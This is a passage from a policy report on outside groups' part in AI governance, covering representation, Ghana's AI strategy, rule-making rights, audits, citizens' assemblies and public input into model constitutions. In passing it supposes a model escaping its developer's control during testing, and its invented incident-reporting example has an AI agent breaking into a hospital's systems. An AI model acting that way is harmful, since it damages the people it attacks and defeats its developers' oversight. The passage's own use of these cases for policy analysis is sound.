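An independent group may still represent very few people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 24 senior advisers. Twenty were at institutions in North America or Europe, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one each in Brazil and Chile. None was at an African institution, though one worked on Africa for an American think tank. The UN's scientific panel is more evenly balanced because states insisted on it. Without that pressure, most participants tend to come from English-speaking groups that can afford staff and travel.

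The shortage of computing power is also much worse in poorer countries. A researcher in a G7 country may wait half an hour to see the result of a change to a model, while one in Africa waits six days, according to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025). At those rates, the first researcher can make thousands of attempts in a year and the second about sixty.

A government in the global South can leave people out as well. Ghana's AI strategy for 2025 to 2035, which President John Mahama launched in April 2026, relies heavily on schools. Education is the first of its eight pillars, and the strategy aims to train more than a million young people in AI by 2033. Nyaaba and colleagues examined who had a visible part in the document. Its acknowledgements name ministries and regulators, and its list of stakeholders covers the public sector, business, civil society and academia. Teachers,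 students, parents and teachers' unions appear mostly as recipients of training or benefits.

Teachers might have noticed some of the strategy's gaps. It calls for students to use AI to become more productive, but has no rules for AI help with homework or exams. It proposes collecting text and speech in Ghanaian languages to train AI systems, but doesn't say how a teacher might use them to explain a difficult idea in Twi or Ewe. It does acknowledge that 4G coverage is 41 percent in rural areas and 88 percent in cities.

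Nyaaba and colleagues worked only from the published strategy, without consultation records, so officials may have met teachers without saying so. Several of the researchers also train teachers or study education in Ghana, and would naturally want their field to have more say. Their evidence is about who gets credit in the text, but it shows how a government can list "civil society" among its stakeholders and leave out the people who have to carry out the policy.

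Workers who help to build AI are also missing from most of these discussions. In 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labelled data for products including Facebook and ChatGPT voted to form a union. They know what the work involves, but few summit organisers would think to invite them. Unions generally have a better claim to represent people than most AI campaign groups, because their members elect and can remove their leaders. The Trades Union Congress, which organised the letter before Bletchley, represents unions with more than five million members, while the Midas Project has one employee, although he may know far more about OpenAI.

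Users have almost no organisation of their own, apart from general consumer groups, but surveys give a rough idea of what they want. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 58 percent of American adults were more worried that their government would regulate AI too little than too much. Campaigners for stricter rules are therefore closer to American opinion than their critics sometimes imply. But legislators cannot work out which rules to write from a general wish for more regulation, and the groups disagree about what those rules should be.

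### Catastrophic risks and present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and three co-authors from her paper on language models replied that the letter distracted from harm AI was already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They too wanted regulation, but wanted rules that would make companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results.

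Rules designed for one camp's concerns can miss the other's. SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, would have fallen far below SB 53's threshold for computing power, and an assessment of how a welfare office's software affects people's rights would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control during testing. The two camps also sometimes want opposite things. Many people who fear catastrophe want to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models, because nobody can recall them afterwards, but many academics want published weights because otherwise they must ask a company's permission to study a model.

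Academics split over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, warning that it would harm open models and university research, and Newsom then chose her as one of the leaders of his working group. Li was also running a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought the bill. She may have held the same view without that investment. But Newsom could have received rather different academic advice by appointing Hinton or Bengio instead.

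The camps agree on some things, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and groups from both signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate. But officials who invite only one camp have not heard from the other, and if money is short, the camp with the richer donor is more likely to attend.

### The same questions for governments and companies

None of this would justify excluding outside groups unless governments and companies did better on the same questions.

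| Participant | Who pays | Who can remove its representatives | What the public can learn about its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Taxpayers, and in some cases the industry | Voters | Budgets and many officials' financial interests |
| AI company | Customers and investors | Shareholders, often the founders | Audited accounts, if its shares trade publicly |
| Academics | Universities, public grants and sometimes companies | The university, though tenure protects many | What journals require, when authors comply |
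| Advocacy group | Foundations, individual donors or members | Its board, or the members of a union | Accounts, but in the United States usually not donors' names |

Elected governments do much better on representation, at least for their own citizens, but their independence is more doubtful. The American government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and it has also arranged to receive a share of the revenue from Nvidia's chip sales to China. People also move between government and industry-funded research. Abdalla and Abdalla mention a professor who had written research indirectly funded by Google and then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which dropped its case against the company. But the commission closed its investigation in January 2013, several days before he was sworn in, so the example needs the same caution as the claim that a grant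 bought an academic's opinion.

Companies are open about whose interests they serve, but their employees have far more money at stake than most of their critics. Roughly 400 current and former employees of SpaceX, which owns xAI, have held shares worth more than $100 million each, according to Fortune (2026). If a Senate committee asks a campaigner to name her donors, it should also ask a company's engineer how many shares he owns.

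## Which arrangements give outside groups real influence?

Outside groups have real influence when officials or companies must respond to them. The arrangements that do most to require this are a court-enforceable duty on rule-makers to answer comments with reasons, and a legal right to check what companies do. Joint chairs, open forums and citizens' assemblies can get outsiders a better hearing, but the organiser can usually ignore the result.

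### Rights in the rule-making process

Publishing a draft while it can still change takes little effort, but officials can ignore the comments. American federal agencies have less freedom to do so because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires them to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain their final choice. A court can block the rule if the agency failed to answer a serious objection. In 2024 the Supreme Court put a federal air-pollution plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not answered one objection adequately.

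The winners in that case were states and companies that opposed the plan. Anyone can use the right to an answer, but businesses seem to benefit most from it. In a 2006 study of more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies appeared to change their rules to suit business commenters but not anyone else. The process can also take years for a major rule.

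Paying outside groups to take part would reduce businesses' advantage over them. California's utilities regulator has a system that could work for AI. A consumer group that makes a "substantial contribution" to a decision can recover the cost of its lawyers and experts from the utility company. But the group gets the money only afterwards, so it must be able to afford the work upfront.

Rights over the agenda are rarer. A million EU citizens can petition the European Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must reply, but it need not propose anything. A petition to ban biometric mass surveillance collected fewer than 100,000 signatures. The AI Act gives a stronger right to a panel of independent scientists, who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous general-purpose model. The Commission can then demand information or test the model. A joint chair, like those in Geneva,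 can influence which questions a meeting discusses but has little control over a text that somebody else writes.

The fullest list of procedural rights comes from NETmundial+10 (2024), a follow-up to Brazil's 2014 meeting on internet governance. Its São Paulo guidelines contain 13 principles and 12 steps, from defining the issue to monitoring the result. In the eighth step, organisers revise their draft after consultation and report how they considered the comments, and why. The tenth calls for ways for the wider community to react if the outcome goes against its interests. EFF, an American digital rights group, thought the guidelines could help civil society in UN treaty negotiations.

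The São Paulo guidelines are voluntary. The Internet Governance Forum was meant to look after them, but two years later supporters were still looking for a clear mechanism to maintain them and monitor their use, according to UNCTAD's *Workshop for operationalizing the São Paulo multistakeholder guidelines* (2026). The eighth step would have answered a common complaint about the UN's Geneva dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) records that participants at a session the next day asked how the UN used their contributions, and that some called the consultations "more monologue than dialogue". A Swiss official told the same session that preparations for the 2027 summit would be consistent with the guidelines. If so, Switzerland should publish its reasons for rejecting proposals.

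### How the Global Index scores governments

The Global Index on Responsible AI tries to measure whether governments in 135 countries and jurisdictions offer rights like these. In *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), Adeleke, Adams and colleagues describe one of the index's 38 indicators, which covers government mechanisms for including civil society. Researchers look for public evidence of three things: that the government consulted civil society organisations while drafting its national AI policy, that the policy lets them participate or provide oversight afterwards, and that at least one such mechanism is now working. If the policy is still a draft, its provisions for later participation count for half.

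The indicator accounts for only 2 percent of a country's score, before a penalty for dangerous government uses of AI. The index has five equal parts, and civil society engagement makes up 10 percent of each. This indicator is the only measure of that engagement in its part.

The indicator also does not measure influence. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index records whether measures exist and what they contain, but does not directly assess whether they work. A consultation like Colombia's, which did not visibly change the national roadmap, could earn the same credit as one that led to major amendments. A better indicator would compare drafts with final texts and count the comments that got a reasoned answer. The current indicator also covers only governments, so a country could score well even if its AI companies consulted nobody.

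### Rights to check

Once a rule is in force, outsiders need to find out whether companies obey it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines so that they can study risks to society. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. This legal right is the best precedent for AI, because researchers who have it don't need to stay on good terms with the company. But it covers platform data, not the inside of a frontier model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but they get access only when the Commission wants them to.

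A law could protect people who test models without inside access by stopping AI companies from suing or banning them when they look for faults in good faith. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and other supporters signed a letter asking companies for this protection.

A Dutch study shows what outsiders can learn from documents but not from a public summary. Many Dutch cities keep an algorithm register, a public list of the software they use in decisions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs et al., 2026) examines one city's entry for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The researchers worked with four municipal staff, two people from the ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. Six of the eight added to maps of Avola and its safeguards, which the researchers used to work out how the system might fail.

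This turned up hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone. A caseworker might approve a wrong refusal, complaints might never lead to a correction of the software, and a citizen might lack the information to challenge a decision. The register showed that the city had assessed the risks to fundamental rights, but not what it had found. When the city shared the assessment, the researchers saw that officials had answered the question on error rates by writing that errors were so marginal that "no number can be attached". The study was small, the failures it identified were hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. Still, a few informed outsiders with the right documents found gaps that the register did not show.

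Independent audits examine systems more closely, but their influence depends on who decides when an audit is required. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers the following year and found audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tool, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rest had broken it. A law on frontier models would need to specify which models require an audit, who approves the auditor and what the public can see.

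The Global Network Initiative (GNI) runs voluntary checks on its member companies and, unusually, gives NGOs and academics a share in the decision. Every few years, an outside assessor examines how each company has handled government demands to remove content or hand over users' data. GNI's board, where companies hold about half the seats, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to keep its promises. But companies can withhold information or leave. The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned in 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, because the law stopped companies from telling the other members about secret surveillance. The assessments cover privacy and free expression, so an AI version would have to add model safety.

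Whistleblowers can reveal things that no auditor thought to ask about. In 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that people leaving the company risked losing their shares if they criticised it, and OpenAI dropped the threat. Protecting whistleblowers by law costs the public very little, but California's SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on weaker general laws.

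### Deliberation by ordinary people

A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group, roughly matching the population, that hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. This partly solves the problem that most advocacy groups represent few people. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Forty citizens produced 20 proposals, and a separate survey of 734 residents gave a rough idea of wider opinion.

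Citizens' assemblies have mattered most when politicians committed themselves to a next step. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee took up its proposals, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. A 150-member climate assembly in France cost more than €5 million. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them.

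Ireland has not yet extended its success with citizens' assemblies to AI. A parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI in its first interim report (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*) and had to recommend one again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one.

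Campaigners also want to connect local assemblies to the UN. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Connected by Data asks the leaders of global institutions to create "docking points", where they would consider the conclusions of assemblies around the world. The plan is modelled on a citizens' track on climate launched at the COP30 summit, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). The organisers discussed it in Geneva at a day of meetings for 180 people, only 19 of them from governments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). They will need many more governments to take part, because a docking point is useful only if negotiators have to reply to the assemblies' conclusions.

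Companies can ask the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help write an alternative to Anthropic's constitution, which was then a list of principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They recruited 1,002 adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

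The researchers then used voting patterns to sort people into two groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose 90 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agreed with a statement. It would score 0.45 and miss the cut-off of about 0.72, even though three-quarters of all participants agreed with it. With 86 percent agreement in both groups, it would score 0.74 and pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring addresses part of that objection, but it protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough to show up as a group.

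About half the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's own, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They were equally good at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. Its answers were also slightly less typical of American political opinion across the spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give a view. Nobody tested directly whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question was still open.

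Participants shared in the drafting, but Anthropic could have discarded the result. It kept one piece, a principle on disability rights, which it said in March 2024 it had added to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document, after taking advice from outside experts. OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic methods. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. These exercises were about how a chatbot should answer, and none of them let the public decide whether to train or release a more powerful model.

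Most companies that build AI do less than this. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official advice with what developers do, drawing on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 people who worked on AI and interviews with ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 wanted participation to give affected people more power over decisions. Only 11 percent of the developers gave that as a reason for involving anyone, while 58 percent wanted to understand people's needs, mostly to make a better product. Although 28 percent said their system affected the general public, only 4 percent had involved the public.

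Companies also consulted outsiders too late, mostly bringing them in to try a prototype. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or the people it would affect. Eight of the ten said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. The sample was mostly male and British, and it covered commercial AI in general rather than frontier developers. It probably overrepresented people interested in participation, so the real gap between advice and practice may be wider.

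### An invented example: reporting a serious incident

Suppose a country wants a rule on when AI companies must report serious incidents. The country and its drafts are invented, but the clauses resemble real ones. If the regulator writes the rule with five companies, it takes ten weeks. Publishing the draft for comment and responding adds 18 weeks. The regulator could also pay a hospital association, a trade union, a consumer group and two security researchers to join the drafting. Drafting would then take 26 weeks and public consultation another 18, for a total of 44 weeks, slightly longer than the EU's Code of Practice took.

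| Clause | Government and companies, 10 weeks | With open consultation, 28 weeks | Outside groups share in the drafting, 44 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as serious | Death, injury or damage above $10 million | Also severe psychological harm | Also near misses, such as a break-in that someone stopped in time |
| Which models | Those on the market | Those on the market | Also those that only the company's staff use |
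| When the clock starts | When the company confirms the cause | When it has good reason to suspect its model | When it has good reason to suspect its model |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 3 days for a short notice, 30 for a full report |
| Who else hears | Nobody | The public, as yearly totals | The victim at once, and the public in a summary of each case |

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers on 1 March and does $12 million of damage. An engineer at the company that built the model suspects it on 3 March, and the company confirms this on 24 March. Under the first version, the regulator may hear nothing until 8 April. Under the second, the report is due by 18 March. Under the third, the regulator gets a notice by 6 March, and the hospital learns whose model attacked it while it can still use the information.

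These differences are not guaranteed. A good regulator might think of every clause in the third version without help, and outside groups might ask for reports on so many near misses that officials could not read them all. The companies would also improve the third version, because their engineers would point out that nobody can establish a cause in three days, so the first notice has to be short.

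Writing such a rule requires little secrecy, but some of the reports need it because they may describe an unrepaired security flaw or identify patients. The rule can delay publication until the flaw is fixed, require personal details to be removed, and let a few outsiders with security clearance read the full reports so that officials cannot hide embarrassing ones. Trade secrets deserve narrower protection, because a company can call almost anything it would rather not publish a trade secret.

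The extra 34 weeks are a real problem if incidents are already happening. The regulator could mostly avoid it by issuing the ten-week version immediately, set to expire in a year, and using that year to write the better one. The expiry date is essential because companies content with the first version would otherwise have a reason to stall the second.

### Which designs bind companies

| Design | Whom it binds | What outsiders get | Main cost |
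|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer comments | Government | Consultation that a court can enforce | Delay |
| São Paulo guidelines | Nobody | Up to a share in the decision, if organisers choose to follow them | Organisers' time |
| Legal access for researchers | Companies | Evidence | Vetting and privacy safeguards |
| Audits required by law | Companies | Evidence, if the law makes the results public | Fees, and a body to supervise auditors |
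| Whistleblower protection | Companies | Warnings from inside | Some false alarms |
| GNI's assessments | Member companies, until they leave | A share in judging members | Assessors' fees |
| Citizens' assembly | Nobody, unless politicians commit themselves | Consultation | Up to several million euros |
| Public input into a model | Nobody, since the company can drop it | A share in the drafting | Small |

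If AI companies make many of the important decisions themselves, even strong procedural rights will give outside groups no say in those decisions. A ministry can answer every comment on its AI strategy without affecting which model a company trains next. Only the legal rights to check apply inside the companies, and they let outsiders learn about a decision but not take part in it. They also depend on a government that has authority over the company and is willing to use it. Procedural rights can still help outside groups get these rights to check written into law.

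Voluntary arrangements come sooner than laws and, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), can explain a practice in more detail. But they carry no penalty, and Kallina and colleagues' survey suggests that this matters. Only 28 percent of the developers named legal requirements as a reason to involve outsiders, but those who did ranked them second among their reasons. One interviewee who had warned managers about risks to a vulnerable group learned that the company would "do a bit" once bad press threatened its numbers.

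Governments could impose some of these duties without passing a law, by buying only from companies that accept them, as participants in the Global Network Initiative's Geneva session suggested. A contract could require an independent audit or access for researchers before a ministry uses a model. This would bind only companies that want the business, and Anthropic gave up its business with the Pentagon rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. But a company would find it harder to explain rejecting a health service's contract to avoid an audit.
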